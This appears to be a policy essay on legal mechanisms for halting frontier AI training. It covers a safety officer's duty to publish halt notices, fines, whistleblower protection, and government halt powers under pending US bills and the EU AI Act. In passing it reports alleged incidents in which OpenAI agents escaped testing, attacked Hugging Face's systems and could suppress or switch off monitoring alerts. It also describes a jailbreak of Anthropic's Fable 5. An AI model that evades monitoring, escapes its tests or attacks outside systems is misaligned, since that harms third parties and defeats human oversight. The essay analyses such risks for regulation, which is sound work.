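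Moving the account and the dates to the restricted part keeps them from thieves, but it leaves fewer facts in the public part, which then looks more like a bare judgement. The sentence about the failed test is a reasonable compromise because it reports an event without revealing the route. Making the whole notice confidential would not avoid the constitutional problem, since the court blocked the reports on risks to children even though they went to the state on request.

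The first court ruling on an AI disclosure law is somewhat encouraging for the state. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, while xAI's challenge continued. According to the extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use or rely on a model. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient test, and cautioned that xAI might still win.

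xAI appealed. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting transparency, which argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems. At a hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the new climate ruling, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A summary of training data is also a much milder disclosure than an admission that a company cannot keep its model safe.

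The climate ruling is preliminary, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still review it. The appeals court left a lower court to decide whether the valid emissions rules can survive without the part that is probably invalid. If they cannot, the court could strike down all of the emissions reporting rules. A halt law should therefore state that if a court strikes down the duty to publish, the ban on training remains in force and the officer can start the halt by serving her notice on the company and the regulator.

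## How the duty could be enforced against the company and the officer

A halt law can fail in two ways, and each needs its own remedies. Northmoor's head of safety might never publish her notice, even though the trigger has arisen. Hardly anyone may know about this breach, because nothing visible has happened. Or she might publish the notice at 9 a.m. on 3 June and find the training run still going that evening. Continuing the run would then be an illegal act that follows a public warning.

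| Remedy | The officer stays silent | The company trains after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Void contracts | Useless, because no halt has begun | Weak, because suppliers bear most of the loss |
| Court order | Slow, because a judge must first decide whether the trigger has arisen | Strong, because the notice lists what must stop |
| Fine | Must fall on her personally | Works if it costs more than the halt |
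| Loss of permission | Can bar her from similar posts | Can suspend the company's right to train |
| Prison | For lying about the trigger | For ordering staff to ignore the notice |

### Why void contracts would not stop Northmoor

During a freeze, the *Local Government Finance Act 1988* treats a council as having had no power to make a new agreement, even one it had an option to make under an earlier contract. Suppliers are careful because courts enforce such limits. In 1991 the House of Lords held that English councils had never had the power to make interest-rate swaps, which are contracts that bet on changes in interest rates, so the banks on the other side could not enforce them.

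Company law usually protects the outsider instead. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, someone who deals with a company in good faith can ignore limits that its constitution places on its directors. Delaware has a similar rule, because a supplier can't be expected to study every customer's internal documents. These rules concern limits that a company sets for itself, so a statute could still void contracts made during a halt. But the loss might then fall on a firm that delivered equipment without seeing the notice, while Northmoor kept training with the computers it already had.

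It would be better to bind suppliers who know about the halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a government emergency order would bind anyone who had actual notice of it and helped the developer carry on. If a halt law had the same rule, the owner of Northmoor's rented data centre would have to stop the run once it had read the notice. An early draft of California's SB 1047, on the legislative site LegiPlex, would have put a duty on suppliers in advance. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to assess whether the customer meant to use the cluster to deploy one.

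### Court orders

Once the notice is public, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction ordering Northmoor to stop the run. Managers who disobeyed would be in contempt of court and could face escalating fines or jail. American courts normally require proof that the harm would be irreparable and that money could not make up for it, and arguing both points takes time. The FRONTIER Act would remove both requirements for emergency orders. If the government showed that someone had violated such an order or was about to, the court would have to act. A halt law needs the same rule because the model is only two weeks from the dangerous level.

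California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much longer enforcement takes when no law has defined what must stop. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) says the case relies on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, both much older than frontier AI. The state must therefore prove that OpenAI's testing was unlawful. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Under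 a halt law, the state would need to prove only that the officer had published a valid notice and the run had continued.

Enforcement also depends on someone being willing to sue. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general sue. A halt law could also let the responsible officer sue, so that enforcing her notice would not depend on an official's priorities.

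### Fines in proportion

A fine deters a company only if breaking the law costs more than obeying it. A ten-week halt would cost Northmoor a net $200 million. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that broke its own framework would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $70 million for one violation lasting ten weeks. Northmoor would therefore save $130 million by ignoring its officer and paying the fine. A fine of about $2.9 million a day would cancel the saving if the company was certain to pay it, and about $5.7 million a day would cancel it if the company had an even chance of avoiding the fine. The bill's maximum fine for violating an emergency order, $10 million a day, would be enough in either case.

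These amounts are small compared with the revenue of the biggest developers. A developer with annualised revenue of $65 billion takes in about $178 million a day.

| Maximum penalty | How long that developer takes to bring it in |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, no current disclosure statement: $10,000 a day | 5 seconds |
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, transparency and framework breaches: $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes |
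| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders: $10 million per violation per day | 81 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |

A company of this size could treat a fine under SB 53 as a minor expense, because the cap has no daily multiplier and a court must scale the amount to the severity of the violation. Fines for separate violations would add up, however, and comparing fines with revenue, as the table does, understates the burden on a developer that spends more than it earns.

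The EU's percentage cap would allow a much larger fine for this developer, up to $1.95 billion. Kodama and Chen put the start of enforcement at August 2026. But the EU calculates the percentage from the previous financial year's revenue, which helps fast-growing companies. If the same developer took in only $10 billion in that year, the cap would be $300 million, less than two days of its current revenue.

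The best basis for the fine is what the company saved by not stopping. A court could estimate the saving and set the fine at double that amount, with a percentage of revenue as the minimum. Northmoor's fine would then be $400 million. A flat fine of $10 million a day might bankrupt a small developer within weeks but have little effect on a large one.

California's suit shows how low penalties can be under general law. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its commercial arm. If a court counted each of about 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

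The FRONTIER Act's figures may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill is being rewritten and that its sponsors had not released a new full text by 29 November. The July version would have barred states from placing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, which might have blocked a state halt law that relied on a public notice. According to a summary released on 19 November, the rewritten bill would let more protective state laws stand.

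### Losing permission to train

American AI developers have no licence that a regulator could revoke, but the FRONTIER Act would create something similar by banning work without a current disclosure statement. A halt law could let the regulator suspend a company's statement if it kept training despite a notice. The penalty for working without a statement would have to rise well above $10,000 a day, or the company could pay it and keep working.

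The suspension should cover only new training and releases. If it also covered products already in use, hospitals and other customers would suffer for Northmoor's offence, and a regulator would be so reluctant to order it that the company might not take the threat seriously.

### Executives who sign the accounts

Fines on the company do not touch an officer who stays silent. The best-known American attempt to make executives personally answerable for a company's statements is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It works as follows:

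1. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign each annual and quarterly report that a listed company files. They certify that they have read it and that, as far as they know, it contains no important falsehood.
2. They also certify that they have assessed the company's internal controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses.
3. A second certificate carries criminal penalties. An executive who knows that the report doesn't comply faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was wilful.
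4. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, both executives must repay bonuses and profits from share sales for the 12 months after the faulty report. Courts have applied this even where the misconduct was someone else's.

Prosecutors have seldom won convictions for false certification. The first chief executive they charged, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although all five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. A jury convicted Brian Block, a property company's former finance chief, in 2017, and he was sentenced to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was false. When they can, they can usually charge fraud as well, so the certificate adds little to their case.

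The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but increasingly changed real decisions to improve their figures, for instance by cutting research spending. The Act also brought in stricter auditing, and the scandals had frightened executives, so nobody can say how much the signature contributed.

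Northmoor's law could still borrow the signature requirement and have the head of safety certify every month that, as far as she knew, no trigger had arisen. To keep quiet about the contractor's account, she would then have to sign a false statement, which is easier to prove than a failure to form an opinion. Finance chiefs often make their subordinates sign similar statements before signing their own. The head of safety could ask the head of security for one, which would make it harder for him or her to withhold bad news.

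### The officer's choice

Suppose the head of safety cared only about her own interests. Silence would cost her d × P, where d is the chance that somebody discovers the breach and P is the penalty. Publishing would cost her K, the expected damage to her career. She would publish only if

d × P > K.

Suppose publishing gives her a 50% chance of losing her job, which would cost her $4 million in pay and shares. K is then $2 million. If a law protected her from dismissal and limited how much of her pay came in shares, the chance might fall to 20% and the loss to $2 million, so K would be $400,000.

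| Law | Chance of discovery | Penalty | Cost of silence | Cost of publishing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on everything | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $2 million | Silence |
| Heavier penalty | 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | $2 million | Silence |
| Better detection | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 | $2 million | Silence |
| Protection | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $400,000 | Silence |
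| Protection and better detection | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 | $400,000 | Publishing |

The numbers are invented, but they show why lawmakers should not rely on the penalty alone. With weak detection and no protection, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, which is more than most employees could pay. A $1 million penalty would be enough if there were both protection and better detection.

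That calculation assumes the trigger has clearly arisen. If this is in doubt, the officer must also consider whether a court would later find that it had. She would publish if the chance of such a finding was above K ÷ (d × P). In the last row of the table this is 80%, so she would stay silent even if she thought a court would probably find against her. A penalty of $1.6 million would lower the figure to 50%, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "likely". A penalty of $20 million would lower it to 4%, which is too low because she would then halt a $200 million project needlessly over a remote possibility.

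Real officers also have consciences, and some would publish regardless of the consequences for themselves. Others would worry more about angering the chief executive tomorrow than about facing a court in three years. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of punishment, which is another reason to spend effort on detection.

The officer must also bear the penalty herself. If Northmoor could repay her fine or buy insurance against it, P would fall almost to zero. Britain's financial regulator forbids firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff, and a halt law should do the same.

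### Who would notice a missing notice

Investigators often learn of a breach only after something has gone wrong. Xinhua reports that, according to the California complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have had no duty to publish every incident, so the ratio is a poor estimate of d. But the gap suggests that outsiders don't learn of many incidents until someone with legal powers asks. Even investigators may get incomplete answers. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

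The company's own records may also be incomplete. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An investigator relying on those alerts might never learn that a trigger had occurred.

Current law leaves much of this to developers. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

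Three groups could notice that Northmoor's head of safety had stayed silent:

- Engineers who know about the contractor's account and see no notice. They are probably the most useful, provided the law protects them. In a 2024 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips exposed 43% of workplace frauds and internal audits only 14%.
- The annual auditor that the FRONTIER Act would require. The audit would describe any material departure from the framework, but up to a year late, when Northmoor's model might already be on sale.
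- The independent evaluator, who knows what it found and when it told the officer.

The simplest way to raise the chance of discovery would be for the evaluator to send the regulator a dated receipt, without technical details, whenever it sends the officer an adverse finding. If within three days the officer had neither published a notice nor filed written reasons for not doing so, the regulator would ask why. This would bring d close to 100% for failures that the evaluator finds, but for failures that only Northmoor's staff know about, the law would still depend on somebody reporting them.

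### Immunity and needless notices

The officer also needs protection from lawsuits. If the evaluator was wrong about the account, shareholders might try to recover the $200 million from the officer. The law should therefore grant her immunity for any notice she published in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception for developers. They would not be liable for an inaccurate statement in a report on a new model if they made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

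This immunity should not protect a head of safety who stays silent. The bill would give licensed evaluators much broader protection. Nobody could sue them for losses from a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. If the head of safety had the same protection, she could carelessly ignore a finding without being liable to the victims.

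Immunity for publishing and a penalty for silence could encourage officers to publish halt notices whenever they are unsure. American banks have a comparable incentive. They risk penalties if they don't report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them from lawsuits when they do. They file more than four million reports a year, and many observers think a large share of these are defensive. Halt notices should be much rarer, because a bank's report does it little harm and stays confidential, while Northmoor's notice stops its main project and embarrasses its chief executive.

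Still, some notices will be mistaken. A regulator should be able to cancel a notice within days if it has no reasonable basis. An officer who knowingly publishes a false notice, perhaps to help a rival or settle a grudge, should lose her immunity and her post. An officer who makes an honest mistake should face no penalty, because otherwise officers would go back to waiting.

### The officer as scapegoat

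A law that assigns the duty to one person also makes it easy to blame that person for everything. The prosecutions after the corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor are a warning. Juries convicted two engineers, David Geisen in 2007 and Andrew Siemaszko in 2008, of concealing information from the nuclear regulator, and both received probation. The company paid $28 million under an agreement to avoid prosecution, and prosecutors charged no senior executive.

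Northmoor's officer should therefore answer only for what she knew or would have learned with reasonable care. If the chief executive hid the evaluator's finding from her, he should face the penalty in her place. The FRONTIER Act's criminal provision is a good model for holding him liable. It would punish anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or wilfully directs or induces a violation, with up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A similar provision for halts would cover an executive who told engineers to restart the run. A halt law could also make it an offence to pressure the officer into silence.

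### When the notice is evidence against its author

Suppose the head of safety learned about the account on 1 June but lost her nerve and published nothing until 20 June. If late publication is a crime, her notice may help to convict her. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so she might refuse to publish. The law would then have made her more likely not to halt the work at all than to halt it late.

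Northmoor could not use this argument, because American companies have no such privilege. An employee who holds a company's records usually cannot refuse to hand them over either, even if they incriminate her. It is less clear whether the law could make her write a new statement. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that a gambler could refuse to register for a tax when registering would expose him to prosecution. Three years later, in *California v. Byers*, it upheld a law that made drivers stop and identify themselves after an accident, partly because the law served road safety and did not single out likely criminals. A halt notice looks more like the accident law, because it protects the public and most officers who publish one will have done nothing wrong.

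German insolvency law addresses the same problem by requiring directors to answer the court's questions even if the truth incriminates them, but barring prosecutors from using those answers against them without their consent. A halt law could stop prosecutors from using an officer's notice as evidence that the officer was late, while letting them prove the delay from the evaluator's receipt. In the United States, prosecutors would probably have to show that they had not found the receipt through the notice, so the evaluator should send the receipt to the regulator before the officer publishes anything.

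Lawmakers could avoid most of the difficulty by making silence a civil offence, punishable by a fine and a ban from similar posts, because the privilege does not protect people from purely civil penalties. They could reserve prison for officers who sign false certificates and executives who order a halted run to continue. An officer who was 19 days late would then have a strong reason to publish on the twentieth, especially if the fine grew each day.

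## Halts ordered by governments and courts compared with a duty on an insider

So far, someone inside Northmoor has always started the halt. Governments can also stop AI work, as the American government did in June 2026. Several proposals in Congress would let officials or judges do so under a fixed procedure.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter citing national security and ordered it to suspend all access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5 was a less restricted version for selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

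Anthropic disabled both models for every user that day because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one in Fable 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the problem with American officials.

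Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it on three points:

- The evidence. The government had described one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that people already knew about, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.
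- The standard. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If a narrow one justified a recall, it argued, the same rule would stop almost every new release in the industry.
- The procedure. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute and based on technical facts.

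The government published no finding that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account, so they could not tell whether the directive had anything to do with the government's quarrel with the company. The Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and senior officials had clashed publicly with its leaders.

Officials restored access in stages, first letting a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 in late June. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, 19 days after the order. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter Anthropic had trained to block the jailbreak also rejected harmless programming tasks more often, and that Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations.

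*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the terms for lifting the controls went beyond the filter. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for its future models. The department said it could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. A company cannot easily refuse such terms while its best product is off the market. Northmoor's notice, by contrast, would state on the first day of the halt the condition for resuming work.

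Officials may not always need an order to delay a release. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full launch at the government's request.

### What officials could stop under the pending proposals

Of the five outside powers below, only the EU's is law.

| | Who decides | Finding required | What can stop | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment and internal use | A hearing in the department, then a federal court |
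| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has already happened | Use of the model, up to a complete shutdown | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Release and use | A judge decides before the halt |
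| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Undecided, with a possible role for federal courts | Undecided | Release of models the government considers unsafe | Federal court |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Sale in the EU | A hearing for the company, then the EU's courts |

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed procedure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, an attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An order would work like this:

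1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent and issues a provisional order, which binds the company on delivery. The company normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
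3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Unless it had a constitutional claim, a company could be under a halt for 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence. It could at any time ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

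The Secretary would never be required to act, even after an evaluator reported an imminent catastrophe. Only the largest developers would need an evaluator, so the Secretary would depend on incident reports and tips for the others.

The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any order that broke this rule. These provisions might not have prevented the June directive, because an administration can give a different reason, such as espionage, or no reason. The company would then have to prove the real reason.

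The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing goals nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers agents that escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July. The bill also covers only companies that offer their models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

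Anthropic has not published its draft bill, so the details come from press reports. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a rule under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would give the government a clear power to stop models like Anthropic's, but would make it much harder to repeat the June directive.

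Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a different approach, a duty of care for AI developers. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. This duty would suit an officer-triggered halt well, because a company that could not produce the proof would have a known unmet obligation. But the negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" meant or how much power the government would have to block a model.

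The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can test a model itself, and an independent scientific panel can prompt it to do so with a formal alert. It can then ask the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. But its power to restrict a model applies to sale in the EU, and the Act does not expressly let it stop a training run.

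The American proposals had made little progress by 1 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were rewriting it, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. On 5 November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

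### Whether a state could create the duty first

No federal AI statute now prevents a state from placing a duty to halt on a company's officer. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reports that the President has threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considers harmful to American dominance. The threat could discourage a state from passing such a law, but it would not invalidate one.

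A new federal statute could override an officer's duty under state law through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides state law. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would ban new state rules about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so it would affect some parts of an officer's duty differently from others.

| Part of the state's law | Likely result under the July text |
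|---|---|
| A named officer | Survives |
| A trigger based on insecure weights | Survives |
| A ban on further training | Survives |
| A public notice of the failure | Barred as risk disclosure |
| An evaluator's signature before restarting | Barred as outside verification |
| A fine for failing to halt | Survives |

A state could try to save the duty by having the officer first order the halt in writing inside the company. Northmoor's engineers would still know they had to stop. But the bill's definition of disclosure covers information given to the public or any "other person", which might include the owner of a rented data centre. The public would also learn nothing, and the chief executive could more easily ignore an order that only his own staff had read.

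Developers could also make a broader argument, because federal law can override a state law that obstructs its purpose, even in an area the statute does not list. Northmoor could claim that Congress meant the Secretary of Commerce to decide when frontier work must stop. The state would reply that the bill's exclusivity rule mentions only federal officials and that Congress listed the barred areas carefully. The state's argument seems stronger, but a judge might suspend the state's law during the case.

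Whether a state could ban training will depend heavily on the wording of the final federal statute. In June the same sponsors released a draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have ruled out such a ban because, according to McGuireWoods, it barred any state law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful overall. The rewritten FRONTIER Act may allow a state ban, since according to the November summary more protective state laws could stand. Anthropic's draft would override state laws in roughly the same three areas as the July text. The AI Kill Switch Act has no general pre-emption rule.

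### Four premises for an insider's duty

If officials get the power to halt models, lawmakers will ask why they should also place a duty on someone like Northmoor's head of safety. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. People inside a company learn of a danger before anyone else.
2. A personal legal duty makes them more likely to act on it.
3. A halt that takes effect automatically is faster than an order.
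4. A halt for an unmet obligation comes earlier than a halt for an imminent catastrophe.

A duty on insiders to halt work would achieve nothing unless they knew of dangers and acted on them. How much it would add to a halt ordered by a government or court depends on the assumptions about speed and timing.

### Who learns of a danger first

The two best-known cases of 2026 seem to contradict the claim that insiders know first. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. In July, Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems several days before OpenAI reported that its own agents were responsible.

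But outsiders could examine Fable 5 because it was on sale, and Hugging Face noticed the agents because they had broken in. Nobody outside Northmoor can examine a half-trained model or the list of accounts that can copy it. OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs two months before the July attack. The premise therefore holds for training and internal use but is much weaker for models already on sale.

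Even during training, what one engineer knows may never reach the responsible officer. Lawmakers could address both weaknesses by requiring outside researchers' findings to go to the officer as well. Anthropic's officer would then have received Amazon's report and would have had to make a written decision on it.

### Whether a duty changes what insiders do

An officer may stay silent to protect her job, and better protection, detection and penalties could change that decision. They would do little about an officer who sincerely agrees with her employer, because penalties do not deter people from a breach they do not believe they are committing. Anthropic's public position in June was that the jailbreak was minor. If its Responsible Scaling Officer had been under a legal duty to halt work and had shared that view, he would have seen nothing that triggered the duty and published nothing.

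Whether this is a flaw depends on who was right about the jailbreak. If it was minor, the officer's judgement would have spared customers a 19-day interruption, but if it was serious, the duty would have failed when the public needed it. A legal test based on what a reasonable officer would conclude would help a court decide afterwards, but it would not stop the model in the meantime.

The duty is more useful when insiders disagree. Northmoor's head of safety already thinks the run should stop, and the duty gives her a legal reason to insist. Such disagreements may be common, since companies employ safety staff partly to raise objections. But nobody has measured how often safety staff would halt work if the law required it, so this premise has the least evidence behind it.

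### How quickly each halt takes effect

An outside order can be very fast. The June directive took effect on receipt, and Anthropic had disabled both models by the end of the day. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would also bind immediately. On this evidence, an automatic halt saves no time once officials have decided to act.

Most of the delay comes before that. Suppose the evaluator discovers the contractor's account on day 0, the model becomes dangerous two weeks later, and the Secretary of Commerce needs a week to decide.

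| Route | Earliest likely halt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's duty | Day 3 | She must decide in writing within three days |
| FRONTIER Act, if the evaluator considers a catastrophe imminent | Day 10 | Up to three days for the referral and a week for the Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, if the evaluator only withdraws an earlier favourable finding | Day 14 | Up to seven days for the evaluator's report and a week for the Secretary |
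| EU AI Act | Day 14, and perhaps never | The company normally gets ten working days to respond, and the power to stop training is doubtful |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Perhaps never | Press reports describe blocking release or use, and Northmoor is only training |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | Nobody has yet stolen or misused the model |

The officer's duty would save about a week compared with the quickest outside route, though an alarmed Secretary could act on the day of the referral. That week would be valuable when the company has only two weeks, but it would matter less for a slow-moving problem, such as the loss of safety staff over time.

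The officer's speed also means she could stop a sound project in three days on a mistaken finding, whereas the Secretary would normally have to hear from the company first.

### Stopping before a catastrophe is imminent

Northmoor's model is not yet dangerous, and even after day 14 a theft might never happen, so a cautious Secretary could reasonably decide that no catastrophe was imminent. The head of safety has an easier question, because she only needs to know whether the company can keep its promise in time.

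An earlier trigger will cause more unnecessary halts, since most broken promises never lead to a disaster. Under the cost rule above, a $200 million halt that would prevent half of a $10 billion loss breaks even at a 4% chance of that loss, or 24 needless halts for each useful one. If the law covered trivial obligations and only one halt in 100 was useful, it would cost four times as much as it saved. If each halt cost only $20 million, the law would break even at 249 needless halts for each useful one.

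Anthropic's complaint in June about recalls over narrow jailbreaks was also about a low threshold. A short statutory list of serious obligations would address that complaint better than requiring a halt only once a catastrophe is imminent, when it might be too late to prevent.

A more basic objection is that an early trigger does not require an insider. Congress could let the Secretary stop work over a broken promise, much as the European Commission can restrict the sale of a model without proving that a catastrophe is near. The objection is correct, so the premise about timing by itself supports only an early trigger. It supports placing the duty on an officer only when combined with the premise that insiders know first, because officials cannot act early on a failure they have not heard about.

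There is also a political reason to give the early trigger to an officer. An official who can stop any company over any broken promise could use that power against companies the government dislikes. An officer can stop only her own employer and has no obvious reason to do so on a politician's behalf. Lawmakers who remember the June directive may trust her with an earlier trigger than they would give a cabinet secretary.

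### Officer, regulator or both

Lawmakers could require an officer to halt the work, rely on orders from governments and courts, or combine the two by giving the officer the duty and letting a regulator act when she does not.

| Situation | Officer alone | Outside order alone | Officer with a regulator behind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer finds a failure and publishes a notice | Halt within days | Halt only once officials learn of the failure and decide | Halt within days |
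| The officer knows and stays silent | No halt | Halt if somebody tells officials | The regulator can order a halt |
| The officer sincerely but wrongly thinks the company complies | No halt | Halt if officials disagree with her | The regulator can order a halt |
| A model on sale starts to cause harm | Halt if the officer accepts the evidence | Halt if officials accept the evidence | Either can start a halt |
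| Officials want to stop a company for political reasons | They have no power to do so | The company must wait for a court | The company must wait for a court |

The combined design is the best at handling an officer who stays silent or is mistaken, cases in which a design that relies only on the officer fails completely. However, officials could misuse their power, so the combined design needs better safeguards than Anthropic had in June.

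How much the regulator adds depends on whether it gets information from anyone besides the officer. Let a be the chance that the officer halts dangerous work in time, and r the chance that the regulator does so when she does not. The chance of a timely halt is then

a + (1 − a) × r.

Suppose the officer acts in 60% of cases. If the regulator learns of failures only from her notices, it acts in none of the remaining cases, and the share in which either of them acts stays at 60%. If evaluators also send the regulator dated receipts for adverse findings, and it acts in half of the remaining cases, that share rises to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a second decision-maker is of little use without a separate source of information.

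An officer might become less willing to act if she knew that a regulator could do it for her. If her share fell from 60% to 40%, the total would be 70%, still above the 60% she would reach without a regulator. The total would drop below 60% only if her share fell below 20%. The law could discourage her from relying on the regulator by stating that its failure to act is no defence for her own.

At Northmoor, the combination could work as follows. The evaluator reports the contractor's account to the head of safety on day 0 and sends the regulator a receipt. By day 3 the head of safety has published nothing, so the regulator asks for her reasons and the evaluator's full finding. On day 5 the regulator concludes that the company cannot keep its promise and orders it to stop the run for seven days. The order states the reasons and the condition for resuming. If the regulator wants a longer halt,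 it must persuade a judge by day 12, two days before the model would become dangerous.

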